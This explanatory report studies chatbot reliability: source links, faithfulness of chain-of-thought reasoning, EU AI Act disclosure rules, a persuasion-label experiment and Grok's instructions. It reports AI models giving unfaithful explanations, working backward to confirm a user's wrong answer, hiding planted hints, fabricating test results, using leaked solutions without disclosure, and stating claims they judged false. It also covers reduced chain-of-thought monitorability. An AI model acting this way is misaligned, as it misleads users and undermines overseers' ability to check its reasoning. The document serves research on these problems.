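| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
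| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Ideally, people would agree with every right answer and no wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, although the rise for right answers was not significant on its own.

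The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible to begin with.

Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. In one, it answered "yes" to the Brazil question but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. When Theta was wrong, 69.7 per cent of participants agreed with it if its explanation was inconsistent, and 83.3 per cent if its explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had this flaw, and the researchers had not introduced it deliberately, so something else about those three questions may account for part of the gap.

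The best format depends on how often the chatbot is right. With Theta right half the time, participants got 52.6 per cent of answers correct with links alone and 51.5 per cent with links and an explanation. If people reacted the same way to a chatbot that was right 90 per cent of the time, they would get about 69 per cent correct with links alone and 74 per cent with both, because trusting it would mislead them less often. They would do even better by accepting every answer. This calculation is only a rough guide, because people who know that a chatbot is usually right would probably reject fewer of its answers.

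### Why links and explanations have different effects

An explanation comes from the same model as the answer, so a reader who doesn't know the subject has nothing independent to compare it with. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well each reply justified its answer. Replies with an explanation but no links scored about the same whether Theta was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51).

Explanations also made people feel they had finished. When Theta gave a correct answer without an explanation, 71 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question. With one, only 28 per cent did, and the figure was almost the same when Theta was wrong.

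A link leads to text that the chatbot did not write. It saves the user from having to find a source, and a good source will contradict a wrong answer. Participants took longer when they had links, especially when Theta was wrong. They averaged 1.39 minutes when a wrong answer came with links and 0.89 minutes when it came alone. Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against Theta's answer when the linked sources contradicted it.

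But links can also persuade people who never open them. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, and links raised people's confidence in their own answers even when Theta was wrong. The links in this experiment were all real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy, so the faults the broadcasters found seriously limit how far this result applies. An answer with ceremonial citations might affect readers more like an answer with an explanation, because it looks complete but gives them nothing to check.

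### How often people check

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had links but did not open any. Most people got the answer wrong even with a good source open. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway.

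People probably check sources more often when they are being watched. In an earlier part of the study, 16 people thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT, and they opened sources about 64 per cent of the time. In the online experiment, participants did so about 26 per cent of the time.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to ordinary use by letting people look anywhere they liked. They gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was right about half the time and always linked to its sources. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. 82 participants visited web pages other than AI tools on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check, but whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on checking. People seemed to check out of habit rather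 than because they had noticed something wrong with the answer.

Only 1 per cent of the non-AI pages participants visited came from links the chatbot supplied. Those who checked mostly ran their own searches, helped by a search button next to the chatbot. This is a reasonable habit, since the sources a chatbot chooses may share its mistake. Even so, visiting more web pages did not make participants more accurate. One likely reason is that Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which online sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results.

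Their participants had agreed to install tracking software and earned a small bonus for each right answer, so they may have checked more than most people do. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, used the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. When a results page had a Google AI summary, people clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1 per cent of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

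Some of these people may not have needed to check, for instance because they already half knew the answer. The researchers also counted only the first three cited links and the next page a person visited, so they would have missed some checks. Google's summaries also differ from a chatbot because they appear above search results that people can use instead. But even if the true figure were several times higher, most readers of a wrong summary would never see the source that could correct it.

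Surveys give much higher figures. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reported an Ipsos survey for a UK publishers' trade body in which 34 per cent of people said they would click on at least one media link when using a Google search with an AI summary, and 26 per cent of ChatGPT users said the same. These are shares of people, not visits, so they cannot be compared directly with the browsing records. People may also overestimate how much they check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a survey in which 87 per cent of researchers said they always verified AI-generated references, while 42 per cent admitted to copying reference entries without checking them.

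Designers could make claims easier to check by having the chatbot show the relevant sentence from the source, with its date, beside the claim. A reader would then see "2006" without opening the page. Kim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, putting the sources above the explanation, because a satisfying explanation may leave people less inclined to look further.

Links can help the few people who check them, including journalists and the chatbot's provider, even though most users ignore them. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation had begun while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer marked the answer as inaccurate and unfair to the police.

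## Whether the reasoning a chatbot shows is the reasoning it used

A linked source lets a user compare a chatbot's answer with text the chatbot did not write. Many chatbots also explain their reasoning, either in steps before the answer or when a user asks how they got it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a simple case in which a model answered correctly but its explanation did not accurately describe how it had produced the answer.

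### How a Claude model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9.

Schools teach this method, but the researchers found that the model used two sets of components working in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum by treating the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60, and arrived at a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit. It responded to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and arrived at a total ending in 5.

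The estimate of 92 and the last digit of 5 are enough to identify the sum as 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This method gives the right sum as long as the estimate is off by no more than 4, so the model does not need to carry anything.

The model's explanation was partly right. The method it described and the one it used both rely on the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5, which the model has memorised much as people do. It said that it also carried the one and added the tens in a separate column, but it did not. The researchers found the same pathways when they traced the answer in the conversation where they had asked for the explanation, so the model had not switched to the schoolbook method there.

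Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition from texts in which people explain it, but it learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps led to correct sums. Nothing in training forces the explanation to match those steps. "Lying" is therefore a poor description, since there is no sign that the model could inspect its own steps and chose to describe something else.

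Not every model adds in this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles moving an hour hand forward. An explanation that described the method taught in school would not be faithful for those models either.

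### How the researchers traced the sum

Lindsey and colleagues found the model's individual neurons hard to interpret because many of them seemed to take part in unrelated tasks. They worked around this in four steps:

1. They built a stand-in for part of the model from 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas. As *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, explains, they trained the stand-in to approximate the part it replaced.
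2. They labelled the features by looking at what made them active. For arithmetic, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums each feature responded to.
3. For a single prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature affected the others and the final word. They removed the weak connections and grouped similar features, which left a diagram of the main steps.
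4. They suppressed or swapped features in Claude itself and checked whether its output changed as the diagram predicted.

The last step is essential because the diagram describes the stand-in, which only approximates Claude. In one such test, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram suggested that it first identified Texas and then Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento".

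Researchers also tested Claude's addition features where the need for addition was less obvious. The feature for "6 plus 9" was active when Claude predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for "9 plus 9", Claude's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses these features to get the last digit.

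The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those cases, the diagrams capture a small part of what the model does. The stand-in model also leaves out the process that selects which earlier words to use, so a diagram may show that a word influenced an answer without showing why the model used it. Nobody runs this kind of analysis on the answers ordinary users receive.

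### Steps written before the answer

In the addition case, Claude gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have helped to produce it. A model writes a chain of thought before the answer and then uses it as input, so the written steps may be the ones that produce the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced three written calculations by the same model and found that only one showed the steps the model had used.

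| Problem | What the model wrote | What the tracing suggested |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | It worked out the root | It did work out the root |
| The cosine of 23,423 | It had used a calculator | It guessed, and it had no calculator |
| The same cosine, multiplied by 5, after the user reported getting 4 | The cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 | It divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would fit |

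In the last case, the user asked the model to check a result, and the model appeared to confirm it. The cosine is actually about 0.76 (in radians), and five times that is about 3.8. When the researchers changed the result the user suggested, the model's written steps changed to reach the new one. The steps did not change in this way for the square root, which the model could calculate itself.

A user would have little chance of telling from the text alone that the chatbot worked backward. The calculation reads like a forward one, and its last step, 5 × 0.8 = 4, is correct. The user could detect the problem only by looking up the cosine.

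### What companies show their users

Chatbots built on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, may display the whole chain, a summary that another model writes, or only the answer. Four leading companies started with different policies, but three were showing summaries by the middle of 2025.

| Company | First display | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, September 2024: a summary | More detailed summaries from February 2025 |
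| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024: the full chain | Summaries from May 2025 |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025: the full chain | No move to summaries by mid-2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: the full chain, as a research preview | Summaries of long chains from May 2025 |

When OpenAI launched o1, it gave several reasons for not showing users the model's raw chain of thought. It wanted to read the chain for signs of trouble, such as a model planning to manipulate a user. It argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain to please users or follow its content rules, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training. It also cited competitive advantage. Rivals can use a model's written reasoning to train their own models cheaply.

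DeepSeek took the opposite view of competition, publishing R1's weights and allowing others to train on its output. Anyone who runs R1 on their own computers can read its full chain of thought, whatever DeepSeek's app displays. The same is true of the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, but OpenAI advised developers not to show the raw chains to users because they could contain invented or harmful material.

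Anthropic first showed the full chain of thought because it thought this would help users understand and check Claude's answers. It also warned that the text might not reflect the reasoning Claude used, and that people could study it to get round Claude's safeguards. With Claude 4, Anthropic had a smaller model condense long chains, and estimated that only about 5 per cent of all chains needed this. Google presented its summaries as a clearer format, but some developers complained because they had used the full text to find out why their prompts went wrong.

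OpenAI's argument about training is better than it may sound. If people rate chains of thought, a developer will be tempted to reward the ones that look sensible, and a chain can look more sensible if it leaves out an embarrassing influence. Anthropic follows a similar rule, and confirmed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report on the model's tests and risks, that it still did not train on the chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). But the argument only supports not training on the chain, and a company could do that while letting users read it.

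Summarising a chain of thought can remove further information. Suppose the chain of thought mentions an important influence in 40 per cent of the cases where there was one, and the summary keeps half of those mentions. The user then learns of the influence in 20 per cent of those cases. This can happen even if the summary describes the main steps accurately, because summaries usually drop passing remarks.

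By September 2026, safety testing separately examined the difference between what a model writes for itself and what users read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, compares the model's "thinking text" with its "user-facing output" and counts important surprises in the thinking text as a fault.

### Testing faithfulness with planted hints

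Researchers cannot trace every answer through a model's internal components, but they can change one thing in the question and check whether the model's explanation mentions the change. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude. In one test they gave the models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, and in another the user suggested an answer.

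One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is plausible. Without a bias in the prompt, the model said it was, reasoning that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. When the prompt contained a biasing pattern of answers, the model said the sentence was implausible, reasoning that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Both explanations read like honest attempts to answer the question, but the second doesn't mention the pattern that had influenced the model.

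The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on the tasks Turpin and colleagues used. They read 426 explanations that supported a wrong answer matching the bias, and only one mentioned the bias. Later work such as *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the experiment as evidence that a model's chain of thought can rationalise an answer that came from a superficial cue.

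Those models had little training in reasoning. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. The hint might be a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, or a message saying that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and giving it the answer.

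The researchers counted only cases in which the model changed to the hinted answer, then checked whether the chain of thought disclosed the hint's role. They also adjusted for answers that change by chance. Suppose 100 answers change to C after a hint pointing to C, and 20 change to one of the other two options. Chance seems to account for about 10 changes to each option, so the hint caused about 90 of the 100 changes to C. If 36 chains of thought disclose the hint, the disclosure rate is 36 out of 90, or 40 per cent.

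Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. With the unauthorised message, however, Claude's rate was higher, at 41 per cent compared with 19 per cent for R1. Summaries of the experiment sometimes give lower figures. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), for example, reports a range of 1 to 20 per cent. Many individual combinations of model and hint fell in that range, but the averages were higher.

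Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so brevity does not explain the omission. In some, the model argued elaborately for the hinted answer without mentioning where the answer came from.

Reasoning models still did much better than older ones at disclosing what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that R1 described a cue's influence in 59 per cent of the cases where it had one, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. They also found evidence that reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training, make its stated reasoning less faithful. If raters prefer "the answer is B because of these facts" to "the answer is B because you suggested it", training will favour the first.

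One study put R1's rate of faithfulness at 59 per cent and the other at 39 per cent. Neither is the model's "true" rate, because the rate depends on the hints and on what counts as disclosure. If a chain of thought mentions that a professor favours B but not that this affected the answer, one judge could count it as faithful while a stricter one would not.

### Contradictions without a hint

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions, which do not usually have an answer hidden in their metadata. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), they asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument each time, so at least one of the arguments must have justified a yes that the model had reached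 some other way.

The rates ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, the same model that disclosed only a quarter of Chen's hints. The two results are compatible because a good reasoning model may seldom contradict itself and still fail to mention an influence on its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on reasoning models, similarly distinguishes faithfulness about planted hints from the faithfulness of reasoning in general.

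### When a task cannot be done without the steps

The strongest defence of displayed reasoning is that a model may need its chain of thought for hard problems, even though it doesn't need one when a hint gives away the answer. With a hint, the model can copy the answer regardless of the reasoning it writes. In a hard calculation, it may be unable to reach the answer without writing down intermediate results, in which case the reader sees at least part of the real work.

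An older method tests directly whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it writes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues gave a model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or rewording it. If the answer stays the same despite an inserted mistake, the model was probably not relying on that step. The model depended heavily on its written steps in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others.

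In August 2025 Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, applied this idea to the hint experiments. They argued in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* that Chen's hints were too easy to use. When they gave models clues that took several steps to work out, the models almost always wrote those steps down, so someone reading the chain could see that the model had used the clue.

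This is a good argument against concluding from the 25 per cent figure that chains of thought are worthless. The figure covers influences that take no effort to follow. But such influences are probably common in chatbot use. A remark like "my doctor thinks it's nothing" can affect an answer without any calculation, and a user would want to know if it had.

The defence also depends on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, which changes as models improve. A calculation that needed ten written steps in 2025 may need two in a later model. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in the model card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast connected this with "recurrent depth", a design in which the model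 leaves less legible traces of its processing. OpenAI added that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to avoid detection, so they are a weak guide to what an ordinary user could learn from the chain of thought.

### Measurements from 2026

Faithfulness still varies widely between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a 2026 study in which Young tested 12 models with published weights and found faithfulness rates from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. A user therefore cannot assume that a larger or more accurate model gives a more faithful account of its reasoning.

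Training for correct answers may even make explanations less faithful. The same paper cites an experiment in which rewarding models only for verified correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady. Chen and colleagues, however, had found that this kind of training raised disclosure at first, though disclosure then levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on a harder one. The studies disagree about the direction of the effect, but neither gives reason to expect that training for accuracy alone will produce faithful explanations.

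*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites other work suggesting that models may write part of their reasoning after they have chosen an answer. In one experiment, researchers corrupted individual steps and found that the steps stopped affecting the answer 70 to 85 per cent of the way through. In another, models had settled on an answer before they began to write their reasoning. A user may mistake the last paragraphs of such reasoning for a final check when they had no influence on the result.

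A chatbot's chain of thought and its final answer can also differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies cases of this in open-weight reasoning models. If the chain of thought mentions a hint and the answer omits it, a user who sees only the answer won't learn about the hint.

Anthropic measures discrepancies between a model's thinking text and its user-facing output. In about 4,100 automated test investigations of each model, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Because the measure compares two texts that the model wrote, it misses a false account that appears in both, such as a false claim that the model carried the 1 when adding two numbers.

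In another test, Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks in which the solution was already somewhere on the computer, for example in a newer release of the same software, and checked whether Claude's final message told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1 per cent of the time. Some earlier Claude models did better and others did worse, but the sample was too small to be sure that Mythos 5.1 was worse than the models that did better.

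This is close to a hint experiment in a realistic setting, except that the final message takes the place of the chain of thought. The copied code may work perfectly, and many users would be happy with it. But a user who wants to know whether Claude can fix the next fault when there is no solution to copy would draw the wrong conclusion from the message.

### Reading a model's internal state

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so its evidence does not depend on the chatbot's own account. Tracing how a model added 36 and 59 was one example. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a newer tool, a natural language autoencoder, which turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity at one word into an English description.

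In one session where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its runs the second "wins decisively". The tool's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". So the information that the result was invented seems to have been present in the model when it wrote the sentence, though the user saw only the claim.

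The tool also revealed cases in which the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its reply. In other cases, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, although its internal state suggested that it had already decided to take it.

Anthropic found these cases mostly by searching conversations that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning, so they can't be used to estimate how common the behaviour is. The tool's descriptions may also be wrong. They are fluent text from a trained model, and someone has to check that they match the internal activity they describe. In the browser game case, the tool's description had independent support, because the chatbot could not run code and so could not have had test results. Without such a fact, a researcher would need an experiment like the Texas swap to choose between the tool's account and the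 chatbot's.

For now, interpretability is more useful to the company that provides a chatbot than to the people who use it. It can help the company discover that a model invents test results, and the company can then train the model differently or warn users about that fault. A warning beside each doubtful sentence would be even more helpful, but the company would first have to show how often the warnings were right.

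### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A user usually reads a chatbot's reasoning to decide whether to accept the answer, and the reasoning does not always have to be faithful to help with that. Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 was unfaithful, but anyone can follow it and confirm that the total is 95. Similarly, if every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the conclusion holds regardless of how the model found it.

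Faithful reasoning can also be useless to the reader. A chain of several thousand words, full of abandoned attempts, might accurately record how a model solved an equation, but few people would finish it. Faithful reasoning can also contain a mistake that the reader doesn't notice. If a chatbot's reasoning shows that it used last year's tax threshold, the user still has to know this year's threshold, or look it up, to see the problem.

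Faithfulness matters most when the user cannot check each reason, or when the reasons could all be true and still not be why the chatbot chose its answer. Suppose someone asks which of two boilers to buy and mentions that their brother-in-law likes the cheaper one. The chatbot recommends the cheaper one and correctly states its price, guarantee and size. Without the remark about the brother-in-law, it would have recommended the other boiler and listed its lower running costs. Checking the facts would not reveal this, so the buyer would think they had a second opinion when the chatbot had mostly repeated their brother-in-law's.

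A chain of thought occasionally reveals something the answer hides. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 would contradict its own beliefs when a system prompt pushed it to, for example by claiming that the moon landing was faked. In its chain of thought, the model recognised that such claims were false, but it made them anyway, partly because it judged them to be low-harm. A user who could read this reasoning would know not to believe the answer, but a user shown a summary would learn this only if the summary mentioned that the model considered the claim false.

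Displayed reasoning may not help people overall. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a paragraph of supporting facts made people more likely to agree with a chatbot whether it was right or wrong, and a long chain of thought might well have a similar effect. Companies could reduce this risk by labelling the reasoning as the model's working notes, not an explanation. They could also publish how often each model disclosed planted hints, using the same measure for every model.

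The boiler buyer can run a hint test by opening a new chat and asking the question again without mentioning the brother-in-law. If the recommendation changes every time the buyer leaves out the remark, the remark probably caused the original recommendation. The test is less useful for finding influences the buyer doesn't know about. A shop's chatbot might have an instruction in its system prompt to favour the boilers in stock, and leaving out the brother-in-law would not reveal it.

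## The EU's chatbot label and Grok's published instructions

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but the rule does not make them reveal the system's instructions. A customer can therefore know that a shop's chatbot is a machine without knowing that the shop has told it to favour the boilers in stock. xAI began publishing the instructions for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Two months later, it blamed a scandal on instructions that included a sentence missing from the published files.

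### Who must tell users, and how

Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design any AI system meant for direct interaction with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A town library that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name therefore has this duty, but if it uses another company's ready-made chatbot, that company does. Companies outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their chatbots there.

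The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. On the Commission's reading, the duty covers two-way exchanges in which the system itself replies, including phone hotlines and AI companions. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone must also disclose whom it is acting for. An employee who uses AI to draft messages, then reviews and sends them, does not need to label them. But a company is not exempt just because a member of staff could have stepped in.

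Providers can choose the form of the notice, as long as it is clear and people see it by the start of the first interaction. "You are interacting with an AI system" beside the chat box would do. The Commission considers these insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions
- a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI"
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"
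- a watermark that only software can detect

DeepSeek's old notice, "AI-generated, for reference only", might well have met this standard if it had been in the user's language. Italy's competition authority objected to it because it did not mention errors, but Article 50(1) does not require a notice to mention them.

One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, financial advice, AI companions and chatbots that children use. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system if someone asks or seems confused about it. The Commission does not want reminders everywhere, because people stop noticing banners they see all the time.

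Providers need not give a notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. This is close to the "average consumer" in the Italian cases. The Commission limits the exception to situations with "almost no doubt" about the nature of the interaction. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not. A provider also cannot rely on the exception for a chatbot open to the general public, which includes children and people who know little about AI. On this reading even ChatGPT needs a notice, although most of its users presumably know what it is. (There is a separate exception for systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report it.)

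National market surveillance authorities, which also oversee the safety of ordinary products, do most of the enforcement. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that its AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the model and the chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or when the chatbot is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain.

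The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined up to 300,000 euros. Chatbots already on the market had no grace period for the notice, but their providers got until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it.

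### An accuracy rule for high-risk systems only

Article 15 of the AI Act covers output accuracy. High-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. The article sets no minimum percentage and leaves it to the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

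Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice among the high-risk areas, along with safety components in products such as medical devices. A chatbot that screens job applicants could be high-risk, while one that answers questions about recipes or library opening hours is not.

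Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed it. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. White & Case explain that the delay gives businesses time to prepare, since many technical standards and guidelines are still unfinished.

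The library's chatbot could therefore get half of its closing times wrong and still comply with Article 50(1), provided visitors know it is an AI system. Other laws still apply, including the GDPR's accuracy rule for personal data. The Commission stresses that a proper label does not make a system or its output lawful. Even when Article 15 takes effect, organisations that buy high-risk systems will receive the accuracy figures, but the people those systems assess may not.

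The Commission expects the label to help with errors indirectly. It says Article 50(1) is meant to help people avoid over-relying on the system and adjust their trust in its output.

### An experiment with 1,500 people

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether such a label makes people harder to persuade. Between 26 and 31 July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, such as a flat tax rate. The researchers chose policies on which people had been fairly easy to persuade in an earlier experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after the chat.

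The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to persuade the user with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. The researchers presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Participants had to complete two rounds of conversation and could continue for up to six. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adjust its arguments to the notice.

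| Group | What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|---|
| No label (509 people) | An ordinary chat window | 12.6 points |
| AI label (494 people) | A card before the chat, then permanent banners, stating that they were talking to an AI chatbot | 13.1 points |
| AI label, aim and instructions (497 people) | The same card with the policy the chatbot would argue for, its method, its order to conceal its aim and the text of its main instructions; banners stating that it was instructed to change their opinion | 6.3 points |

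Participants in the two groups with a card had to spend at least ten seconds on it.

The half-point difference between the first two groups shrank to 0.06 points in the researchers' statistical model, which allowed for differences between policies, so it is not evidence that a label makes a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers had decided in advance to treat anything within 3.7 points as practically no difference, and the results ruled out a larger effect in either direction. This is stronger evidence than failing to find an effect, which can happen because a study is too small.

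Adding the chatbot's aim and instructions to the label reduced the rise in support by 6.8 points compared with the label alone. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. Participants who saw the full disclosure argued back more in their heads, found the chatbot more manipulative and felt about 5 points colder towards it on a 100-point scale, but they weren't significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group with no label (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0), so they didn't resist simply by leaving early.

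### Why the label added little

Of the participants who saw the label on its own, 97.8 per cent remembered it correctly. But participants hardly needed it, since 98 to 99 per cent of every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30 per cent of the unlabelled group remembered a label that had not been there. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that participants recognised the chatbot by its polished, information-heavy replies.

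The full disclosure revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to change participants' minds and to hide this, which they probably had not known. Knowing this gave them a reason to look for weak points in its arguments.

A label might still matter more to people who believe they are talking to a person. This experiment could not show that, because almost none of its participants believed this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite work by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was a human or an AI system, so a label may have little effect on these people's opinions too. But there are other reasons for a label. A lonely person who has grown attached to a companion chatbot would presumably want to know that it is a machine.

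The researchers acknowledge other limits. The full disclosure combined the aim, the method and the order to conceal, so the experiment cannot show which of these mattered. They used one model and one set of instructions, and they tested UK adults even though the law applies in the EU. They had picked policies on which persuasion was likely, though the effect appeared in both the more and the less persuadable halves. People might get used to such disclosures and start to ignore them. Outside an experiment, someone who learns that a chatbot is set up to change their mind can close the window at once.

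Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also measured only how far opinions moved, not whether the chatbot's claims were true, so their results don't show whether participants who resisted persuasion judged well. If the chatbot's evidence was sound, some participants may have been wrong to discount it. However, there is some reason to be suspicious of such evidence. In their earlier experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

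Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose the EU's rules on political advertising as a better model for persuasive chatbots. Those rules, which do not cover chatbots, require advertisements to be labelled as political and to name their sponsor. A campaign would have little reason to voluntarily disclose similar information about its chatbot, because participants who saw the full disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label alone had neither effect. A campaign could also publish false instructions, so the researchers want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

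### Grok in February and May 2025

Grok's history shows how hard such an audit could be. Grok is both a standalone chatbot and an account that replies to posts on X, Elon Musk's social network. In 2025, three scandals involved its instructions.

In February, Grok was naming Musk and Donald Trump among the leading sources of misinformation on X. Someone at xAI then changed the system prompt to stop this. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI admitted this, blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, and removed the change. But in tests in April, Grok still gave softer answers to the same questions and did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed.

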